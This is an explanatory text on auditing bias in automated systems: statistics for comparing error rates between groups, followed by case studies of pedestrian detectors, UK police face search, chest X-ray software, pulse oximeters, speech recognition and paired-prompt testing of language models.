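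An auditor should therefore always report both groups' miss rates next to the gap. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer and see whether a small gap comes from good detection of both groups or bad detection of both. Reporting both rates also prevents readers from confusing percentages with percentage points, a common mistake that *Writing about health inequality* warns about. For example, *Bias Behind the Wheel* describes the average miss rate for children as "20.14% higher" than for adults, but it is 20.14 percentage points higher, or 85% higher in relative terms.

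A cut-off for the difference between groups doesn't replace each group's error rate, because the difference can be small when both rates are high. Researchers often treat a difference below 0.1, or 10 percentage points, as acceptable, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this as a research convention rather than a legal standard. A detector that missed 60% of adults and 69% of children would meet this cut-off.

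### How the threshold changes the result

Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran each detector at four decision thresholds. The table gives the share of all pedestrians that each of three detectors missed. For ALFNet, it also gives the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind.

| Threshold | Cascade R-CNN | MGAN | ALFNet | ALFNet, side–back gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20% | 15.08% | 7.17% | 3.7 points |
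| 0.25 | 5.63% | 41.87% | 34.11% | 9.8 points |
| 0.5 | 8.14% | 44.36% | 43.94% | 10.1 points |
| 0.75 | 10.80% | 46.98% | 60.62% | 9.2 points |

At a threshold of 0, MGAN misses twice as many people as ALFNet, but at 0.75 ALFNet misses more. ALFNet's gap more than doubles between the first two thresholds and then hardly changes. An auditor who tested ALFNet only at 0 would report that it was a good detector with a small gap, but no car could use that threshold, because it accepts even the detections with the lowest confidence.

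The gap in miss rates narrows slightly at the highest threshold, but this is not an improvement, because raising a threshold far enough closes any gap by making the detector miss everyone. The gap is also zero when the detector misses nobody, so it tends to be largest somewhere in between. Houweling and colleagues found this pattern across 43 countries, where the difference between rich and poor in access to skilled care at birth was largest when about half of all women had it.

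To compare two detectors fairly, it is better to adjust each threshold until both produce the same number of false alarms per image, and then compare their misses. Using the same threshold for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because a score of 0.5 may reflect much more certainty from one detector than from the other. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods for medical risk models, similarly recommends comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate for hospital sepsis alerts. *Bias Behind the Wheel* does not give the thresholds it used, so its miss rates cannot be compared exactly with those of Khoshkdahan and colleagues.

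### False alarms and incompatible fairness criteria

The number of false alarms that a lower threshold adds depends on how a detector's scores are distributed, so Pathiraja and colleagues look at confidence as well as error counts. If a detector gives real people high scores and false detections low ones, a threshold between the two removes most of the false alarms and adds few misses.

A full comparison would include false alarm rates for each group, but pedestrian audits can rarely measure them, because a hedge or litter bin mistaken for a person belongs to no group. In cancer screening, false alarms can be counted by group because they involve healthy patients, each of whom has an age and a sex. *Bias Behind the Wheel* also left distant and partly hidden people unlabelled, so correctly detecting one of them would have counted as a false alarm. The audit therefore omitted the average odds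 difference, a common measure that combines the gaps between groups in misses and false alarms. An auditor can still report false alarms per image for the detector as a whole.

This limitation also determines whether a well-known set of impossibility results applies. The results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. Let b be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are real cases, and let v be the share of alarms that are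 correct. Then

false alarm rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − miss rate).

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups 65% of alarms are correct and the miss rate is 35% (both figures are invented). The equation then gives a false alarm rate of 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When base rates differ, an imperfect system can equalise any two of these three quantities across the groups, but the third will then differ.

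Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They wanted scores to be calibrated, so that in each group about 30% of people who score 0.3 are real cases. They also wanted the average score for real cases to be the same in both groups, and the average score for non-cases to be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises later extensions, including a proof that giving both groups the same share of alarms conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates.

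Some approaches soften the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration only for the scores and equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. *Fair Enough?* (2023) cites work suggesting that a system may satisfy several criteria at once if each criterion allows some disparity.

These theorems apply to tumour detection when the disease is more common in one group, and to face matching when one group has a larger share of true matches. They do not apply to the gap between children and adults in pedestrian detection, so a carmaker cannot use them to explain why its detector misses more children. Every child or adult in the road is a real case, and a false alarm belongs to neither group because no person is there.

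Than describes a different limit, which can affect pedestrian detectors. If even the best possible rule makes errors on one group, any rule with equal error rates across groups must have an average error at least as high as that group's minimum. Suppose that, with a tolerable number of false alarms, no detector could miss fewer than 10% of children. A detector with equal miss rates would then have to miss at least 10% of adults too. Only testing can show whether children are that hard to detect, but Cascade R-CNN's large lead over MGAN suggests that many current misses are avoidable.

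### Testing whether a gap could be chance

*Bias Behind the Wheel* uses the two-proportion z-test, which compares a gap with the variation that chance alone would produce. If m is the miss rate for both groups together, and the audit includes n₁ children and n₂ adults, then

z = (c − a) / √[m(1 − m)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If there were no real gap, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. With 591 children and 19,524 adults, Cascade R-CNN's gap gives a z of about 22, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

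A confidence interval is more informative, because it also shows how large the gap might be. The 95% interval is

(c − a) ± 1.96 × √[c(1 − c)/n₁ + a(1 − a)/n₂].

For Cascade R-CNN this gives a gap of 21.4 points plus or minus 3.6, or roughly 18 to 25 points. More than 99% of the variance under the square root comes from the children, so labelling more adults would hardly narrow the interval. When *Bias Behind the Wheel* discarded four-fifths of the adults as a check, the gap moved only from 21.44 to 21.55 points. The audit also ran each detector ten times, but on the same images, so the repeated runs added no children to the sample.

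The four-fifths verdicts look much less secure once the ratios have intervals. Cascade R-CNN's detection-rate ratio of 0.774 has an interval of about 0.74 to 0.81, and MGAN's 0.805 has one of about 0.75 to 0.87. Both intervals contain 0.8, so this sample is not enough to tell whether either detector passes. Such verdicts can also change for trivial technical reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models with different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the cut-off changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

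These formulas assume independent observations. In one hospital dataset in *Same Model, Different People*, the 43 readmissions in one racial group came from 38 patients. The problem is worse in video, where one child may appear in thirty consecutive frames. Treating each frame as a separate person would make the interval far too narrow.

### How many people an audit needs

An auditor should settle the sample size before collecting images. This depends on the smallest gap worth finding and on the power, the probability that the test will detect a gap of that size if it exists. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs about

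n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c(1 − c) + a(1 − a)] / (c − a)².

Telling a miss rate of 5% from one of 7% takes about 2,200 people per group (7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004). Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number. If adults are plentiful, about 1,300 children would be enough, but *Bias Behind the Wheel* had fewer than half that many. Its sample is large enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but a test on it would often fail to detect a gap of 2 points.

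Roy and colleagues stress that the relevant sample size for a miss rate is the number of real cases in the smaller group. In a pedestrian audit, everyone labelled is a real case. But in a screening programme where 1% of patients have a tumour, finding 2,200 cases in one group requires screening about 220,000 people from it.

A non-significant difference is not evidence that the groups are equal. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found that PRNet missed lighter-skinned people 0.21 percentage points more often than darker-skinned people. The confidence interval extends about 3.9 points either side of that estimate, so the data are compatible with a modest gap in either direction. To claim that two groups are treated alike, an auditor should decide in advance how large a gap is tolerable and show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

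### Small groups

Combining traits quickly produces small groups, for which the ordinary confidence interval is unreliable. If a detector misses none of 20 wheelchair users, the formula for a single miss rate gives 0% plus or minus 0, as though the auditor had proved that the detector never misses one. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, switch to a Bayesian method when any of the counts is below 30. The method starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, then updates on the data. For the wheelchair users, a simple version gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 16%, which much better reflects the uncertainty left after testing only 20 people.

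Some groups are too small for any test to show that they are worse off. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when 90% of the whole population receives the bad outcome, a group needs at least 35 members before even a 100% rate is significantly worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests its method on simulated data with a known gap of 15 points. The method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group that is too small to test unresolved rather than cleared, and publishing its size, its raw gap and the smallest gap the test could have found. The auditor can then collect more data, merge related groups, or look for evidence in how the system works.

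Single-number summaries across many small groups err in the other direction, overstating inequality. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a model that was right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups of 50 people. Chance alone gives the observed accuracies a standard deviation of almost 6 points, and the best and worst groups will typically be more than 25 points apart. Reporting the largest gap would therefore suggest severe inequality even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

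Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance between groups. If the auditor estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, the resampling adds more noise and requires a second correction. The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts income from US census records. Before correction, the rate at which the model recognised high earners appeared to vary by race and by age. After correction, the results were consistent with no variation.

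### Many comparisons and very large samples

If there are no real gaps between groups, an audit that runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor ranks the p-values (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With eight tests, the limits are 0.05 × 1/8 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/8 for the next, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that result and every one ranked before it.

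*Bias Behind the Wheel* compares how often eight detectors missed lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians. The three smallest p-values, calculated from its published rates, are about 0.0003 for RetinaNet, 0.004 for Faster R-CNN and 0.011 for Cascade R-CNN. All three are within their limits of 0.006, 0.0125 and 0.019, and the other five are not. So three general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, even after the correction. But all eight detectors were tested on the same pedestrians. If the lighter-skinned people in those images were further away, that would affect all three results, and the correction would not account for it.

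Very large samples have the opposite problem, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant. With 194,909 pedestrians and a threshold of 0, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that Cascade R-CNN missed people seen from the side 0.4 percentage points more often than people seen from behind. The difference was statistically significant, but Cohen's h was only 0.04. By Cohen's convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The researchers report h because it does not grow with the number of people tested.

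Those labels are not enough to tell whether a gap is dangerous. A gap of 0.4 percentage points means 4,000 additional misses in single frames over a million encounters with pedestrians seen from the side.

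## Audits of face recognition and medical imaging

A pedestrian detector does the most harm when it misses someone. In a police face search, the greater danger is usually a false match, which points officers towards an innocent person. Auditors can therefore compare false match rates between groups. In medical imaging, the main danger is again a miss, but auditors often can't be sure which patients were ill.

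### Who a false match hurts

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for any two faces. A score above the decision threshold counts as a match. In one-to-one verification, the software compares a face with a single stored picture. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* gives smartphones as an example. In a one-to-many search, which is the kind police use, the software compares a face with everyone on a list and suggests the people who look most similar.

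In one-to-one verification, a false match lets a stranger into someone else's phone or account, while a missed match only locks the owner out. The owner is the victim of a false match, so verification protects a group less well when its false match rate is high.

In a one-to-many search, who a false match harms depends on where the pictures come from. Police often start with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and search a database of people they have arrested. A false match then harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture and may now become a suspect, rather than the person in the picture. With live cameras in the street, the software compares passers-by with a watchlist, and a false match harms a passer-by who resembles someone on it. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after such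 a match. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

The chance of a false match also grows with the length of the list. If f is the chance that two different people match and the list holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 − (1 − f)^N, treating the comparisons as independent. If f is one in ten million, a search of 180,000 faces has a 1.8% chance of a false match, and a search of 19 million has an 85% chance. A threshold strict enough for unlocking a phone can therefore produce far too many false matches in searches of a national database.

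### From Gender Shades to NIST

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face software, tested gender classification rather than either kind of matching. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women, but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' updated products and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. The companies were evidently able to reduce the gap quickly once it was made public. But a product that misclassifies a woman's gender may still recognise her correctly, so these error rates are weak evidence about false matches.

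In a 2019 report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how face recognition error rates differ between demographic groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people, taken from US visa, immigration, border and police records. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men, and the oldest and youngest people had more than the middle-aged. Miss rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

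Two exceptions suggest that such gaps are avoidable. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups.

NIST has since turned the study into a continuing evaluation, and publishes false match rates by sex, age and region of birth for each algorithm that developers submit. Middle-aged Eastern European men still typically have the lowest rates, and elderly West African women some of the highest. The overall averages that vendors advertise don't show these differences, so a buyer needs the figures for the particular algorithm at the threshold the buyer will use.

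### The test of the UK police face search

British police forces share about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested Cognitec's software for the report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which became public in December 2025.

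NPL photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the database included the volunteer's own picture, which let NPL measure how often the search missed it. In another 3,914 NPL left the picture out, so any match had to be false. Because NPL knew who every volunteer was, it could tell for certain which matches were correct.

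When NPL applied no threshold and looked only at the best match, the software picked the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. An audit that measured only this would have found almost no gap between groups. The differences appeared once NPL applied thresholds. The first three columns show how often a search for an absent person returned a false match. The last column shows how often, at the strictest threshold, the software found a person who was present.

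| Person in the search photo | False match, threshold 0.8 | False match, 0.75 | False match, 0.7 | Found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

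The software's two kinds of error affected different groups most. At a threshold of 0.9 it missed Black men most often, while at 0.8 it produced far more false matches for Black women than for any other group. It missed Asian men least often at 0.9, but they had the second-highest false match rate at 0.8. Combining the sexes would have hidden much of this, because the 5.5% false match rate for Black people as a whole at 0.8 averages a very high rate for women and a very low one for men. At 0.8, the false match rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for people over 41 (0.1%).

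Press reports said that the software produced false matches almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That ratio is correct at a threshold of 0.8, but its denominator is tiny, and the rate for all white people at that threshold probably comes from a single search. At 0.7, the ratio falls to about 5, but the difference between the two rates grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. Anyone who chose the threshold by the ratio would therefore prefer 0.7, even though a search at that threshold for a Black woman who is not in the database usually returns someone else.

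The sample included only 60 Black women. NPL gives a standard error of 2.6 points for their 9.9% rate, about twice what it would be if each search were independent, which suggests that NPL accounted for repeated photographs of the same person. Even with this larger standard error, the difference between Black women and Black men was statistically significant.

NPL also examined who appears in the search results, since a false match can hurt those people. Most false candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the search photo, so who appears depends partly on whom the police look for. NPL recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.7, as if the mix of search photos matched national arrest figures. Black women made up 1% of arrests in these six groups but 9% of the top false candidates. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of false candidates, and white men made up 69% of arrests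 and 29% of false candidates. With equal numbers of search photos from each group, Black women's share of false candidates would have been 37%. NPL points out that a change in the mix of searches can therefore affect who appears more than the software's differences in error rates between groups.

These rates will differ in real searches. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which makes false matches more likely at any given threshold, and it does not contain equal numbers of people from each group. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, whereas police often search with a blurred video frame. NPL also tested the software without the officers who check its suggestions.

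### A higher threshold, adopted and dropped

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned from an NPL review in September 2024 that the software suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. This was more than a year before the test became public. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the threshold for a match. It reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

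This account is based on council documents that the reporters saw. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, did not deny the account in the reply they printed, but neither the ministry nor the council has publicly confirmed it. Both refused to say which threshold the police now use.

Two published figures are consistent with the report. The *Summary* put the software's hit rate at over 99% at the police's operational setting. In NPL's results the hit rate is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the police were probably using about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps are large. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a software vendor, cites the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If the stricter setting cut that share to 14%, the police are very unlikely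 to have used it for most of that year. The evidence for the reversal is therefore good but indirect.

The software's developers may never have intended to produce more false matches for Black women. But if the documents are accurate, by October 2024 the council knew about the disparity, had a setting that reduced it, and gave up that setting to get more leads, choosing to accept the extra risk to the groups NPL had identified. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches among women than among men.

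The police had a reason to return to the lower threshold, because a stricter one also removes correct matches, each of which could have identified a violent offender. On NPL's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the hit rate from 99% to 92%, and with poor video the loss could be much larger. The fall from 56% to 14% counts searches that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person, so the reported figures don't measure how many good leads were lost. To judge the trade-off, the council would have needed to know how many correct identifications the stricter threshold lost and how many innocent people it kept out of investigations.

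The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match, and that a match is never evidence in itself. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. It is also hard for reviewers to spot a false match, because the software has picked out the faces most like the suspect's from millions.

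The threshold pattern also appears in NEC's software, not only Cognitec's. NPL's 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's live NEC system found that at lower thresholds, more Black people than Asian or white people had false matches, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

The disclosure drew a complaint from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In March 2026 the ICO reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. By August the ICO had audited five forces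 and made 107 recommendations, some about checking for bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In November the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced government plans for a dedicated law and a new independent oversight body.

The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. This is reassuring only if the test included enough people to detect such variation and the police use those settings.

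### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In medical imaging, the harmful error is usually underdiagnosis, in which software reports that an ill patient is healthy. The patient may wait longer for a doctor or go home untreated. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained neural networks on three American collections with more than 700,000 X-rays in total: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health. They counted how often the networks labeled X-rays "no finding" when the patients' records listed a disease.

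In MIMIC-CXR, the networks underdiagnosed women more often than men. Underdiagnosis rates were also higher for patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, and higher still for patients in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The groups with the most underdiagnosis also tended to have the lowest rates of healthy patients wrongly reported as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy, since random error would have raised both rates.

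Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) offered another interpretation in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*. When a network produces more misses and fewer false alarms in one group, it may still distinguish ill patients from healthy ones as well in that group as in others. The shared threshold may just fall at a different point in that group's scores. This can happen if disease is rarer in the group, because the network then learns to give its members lower disease scores, or if the records contain more errors for one group than for another.

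The objection affects how to fix the problem, since changing the threshold might work where a better network would not. But whether or not the objection is right, ill patients in one group still go undiagnosed more often.

Developers have since moved towards foundation models, which learn from very large image collections and which others then adapt to particular tasks. Developers hoped this broader training would make performance more even across groups. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested one such model on CheXpert images from 42,884 patients. Compared with its average across groups, its performance on the "no finding" label was about 7% to 8% lower for women, and its performance at detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was about 11% to 12% lower for Black patients.

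In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared board-certified radiologists with models that learn by pairing X-rays with written reports. These models need no hand-made disease labels, and their average accuracy is close to that of specialists. Across five X-ray collections from several countries, the models underdiagnosed women and Black patients more than the radiologists did, and Black women most of all. If the gap arose only because some patients' X-rays were harder to read, the radiologists should have shown a similar one. Their gap was smaller, which suggests that the models add a disparity of their own.

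### When the medical record is wrong

All these audits need ground truth, the answers that the auditor treats as correct. For the three American collections, these answers came from software that extracted the diseases mentioned in radiologists' reports. If radiologists had overlooked a disease more often in women, the records would list those women as healthy, and the audit would count a network's answer as correct when it missed the disease too.

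Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women have the same lung disease, and doctors record it in 90 of the men and 70 of the women. A network finds 90% of the recorded cases in both groups, so an audit based on those records reports a miss rate of 10% for each. Among the cases the doctors overlooked, which are probably harder to see, the network finds only 20%, or 2 of the 10 men and 6 of the 30 women. In total, it detects the disease in 83 men and 69 women. The true miss rates are therefore 17% and 31%, a gap of 14 percentage points that the audit does not show. The audit also counts the eight correct detections among the overlooked patients as false alarms.

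In general, if doctors overlooked a share u of a group's cases, then

true miss rate = (1 − u) × miss rate on recorded cases + u × miss rate on overlooked cases.

The audit measures only the first of the two miss rates. Its result is correct if the network detects overlooked cases as well as recorded ones, but a network trained on the doctors' records has been trained to label overlooked patients healthy. An auditor who can estimate u can at least calculate limits on the true miss rate. In the example, the women's rate must lie between 7%, if the network finds every overlooked case, and 37%, if it finds none. For men the limits are 9% and 19%. So although the audit shows equal miss rates, there could be a large gap against women or a small one against men.

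More records of the same kind would repeat the same omissions, so the auditor needs evidence that depends less on the original doctor's judgement, such as a biopsy, a more detailed scan, or the patient's diagnosis a year later. But doctors order biopsies and scans for patients they already suspect are ill, so a group they test less often will still have more unrecorded disease. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines this problem in hospital datasets that count untested patients as healthy. Testing a random sample of patients would avoid the problem, but this is expensive, and for invasive tests it may be unethical.

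An audit's findings can depend on which labels it treats as truth, as a study of knee pain shows. Black patients in the US report more pain from osteoarthritis than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. One explanation was that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' own pain reports from the X-rays, instead of the radiologists' grades. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the difference was visible in the knee, in features that the grading system did not capture. If an audit had treated the grades as truth, it would have judged a network that reproduced them to be accurate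 for both groups.

### Pulse oximeters

The error can also enter before any software or doctor makes a judgement. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and measures how much comes out the other side. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light, and a device that doesn't fully correct for this can read too high.

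*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. It measured how often the oximeter showed a fairly safe 92% to 96% when the patient's true oxygen saturation was below 88%, which is dangerously low. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of the 92% to 96% readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second set of records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

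Many hospital systems use the oximeter's reading as an input, including warning scores that alert nurses when a patient gets worse. If an alarm goes off below 92% and a patient with a true saturation of 87% has a reading of 94%, the alarm stays silent even though its software works as designed. The alarm will also appear to work equally well for everyone if an auditor checks it against the oximeter's own readings. The same error enters any model that learns from those readings, and detecting it requires an independent measurement, such as the blood test that Sjoding and colleagues used.

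The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter accuracy. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test each device on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, but two people are far too few to measure a gap in accuracy. In January 2025 the FDA proposed raising the minimum to 150 people across light, medium and dark skin tones, and asking manufacturers to show that accuracy does not differ meaningfully between them. The new guidance would be a recommendation, and it would cover only oximeters sold for medical use, which leaves out many of the cheap ones people buy for fitness. A hospital that replaces its oximeters would still have to recheck every alarm and model based on the old readings.

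## Audits of speech and language models

Pedestrian detectors, face search and X-ray software each do one job, so an auditor can define an error in advance and count how often it affects each group. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions about almost anything, and it can serve people unequally in many ways. It may misread a dialect, lack facts about a country that its training text seldom mentions, or give worse advice when a message is full of typos. It may also fail to recognize that someone is in danger because they describe the danger in unfamiliar words.

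Some of these failures are lower-quality help, such as a wrong answer or no answer. Others are weaker protection, as when a model misses signs of suicide risk in one language, or complies with a dangerous request that it would refuse in English. An auditor has to measure the two separately, because a refusal is a failure if the request was harmless but the correct response if it was dangerous.

### Speech recognition in 2020 and 2026

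Auditors of speech recognition, which turns speech into text, use the word error rate. If the software replaces S words, leaves out D and adds I, and the speaker said N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "he is a pastor" and the software writes "he a faster". It has left out one word and replaced another, so the word error rate is 2/4, or 50%.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They compared 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%. The averages understate the practical difference,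 because a transcript with more than half its words wrong may be useless, and this happened with 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The two sets of interviews came from separate projects in different cities, so differences in recording quality could explain some of the gap. But among Black speakers, errors rose with the number of features of African American English in a clip. In Rochester, where speakers used the fewest of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Word choice and grammar do not seem to explain the gap, because it was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was probably in the part of the software that identifies sounds.

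*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 26,470 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences aloud. Every model made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The difference of 5.7 percentage points is smaller than the 16 points between the 2020 averages, but the ratio is larger, at 3.0 compared with 1.8. These figures are only a rough measure of progress, because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation and the 2026 audit covered downloadable models rather than the five companies' products.

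OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had a much smaller gap in the same test, with error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. Choosing it over Qwen3-ASR-1.7B to narrow the gap would be levelling down, since both groups would get worse transcripts.

Whisper-large-v3 also did badly on Indian accents, with an error rate of 19%. About half of the errors were words that nobody had said. In one clip the speaker suggested growing sea monkeys, and the transcript read "go and see what happens". Clean recordings can hide such problems. When the researchers tested a smaller version, Whisper-small, inserting silence equal to a quarter of each clip's length raised the ratio between the worst-served and best-served accents from 3.2 to 15.

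### How a paired-prompt audit works

Auditors can test a language model with paired prompts, the written equivalent of two people reading the same sentence aloud. They give the model two inputs with the same content but different surface forms, such as spelling, tone, dialect or language, and compare the responses. Some auditors keep the question the same and change only a description of the person asking it.

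Chatbots usually include some randomness, so they can answer the same message differently each time. An auditor therefore has to ask the original question several times too. If a model changes its advice 10% of the time when the same message is repeated, and 17% of the time when the message contains typing errors, the errors account for only 7 percentage points.

Pairing also makes the statistics more sensitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 questions in English and Hindi. It gets 120 right in both languages, 30 right only in English, 14 right only in Hindi and 36 wrong in both. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two versions disagree. If b and c are the numbers right in just one language, the test statistic is

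(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 14)² / 44 = 5.8.

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Treating the same results as two unrelated samples, with scores of 75% and 67%, would give a z of 1.76, which is not significant.

None of this helps if the two versions differ in content or difficulty. A native speaker should check that a rewritten message is natural and keeps its meaning, especially if it is a translation, because errors caused by a bad translation can be mistaken for a weakness in the model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 appeared to solve 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French. Much of the difference came from the scoring program, which did not recognise "2.000" as the French way of writing two thousand.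 The questions also contained errors. In one problem, every second glass was cheaper, but in the German version every additional glass was cheaper. Correcting the scoring and the questions reduced the gap between English and French from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2, or three problems.

For their correction, Peter and colleagues retranslated questions that most of the strong models had failed, and repeated or reworded them until models could solve them. This repairs faulty questions, but it could also remove some that were fairly translated and simply harder for models in that language.

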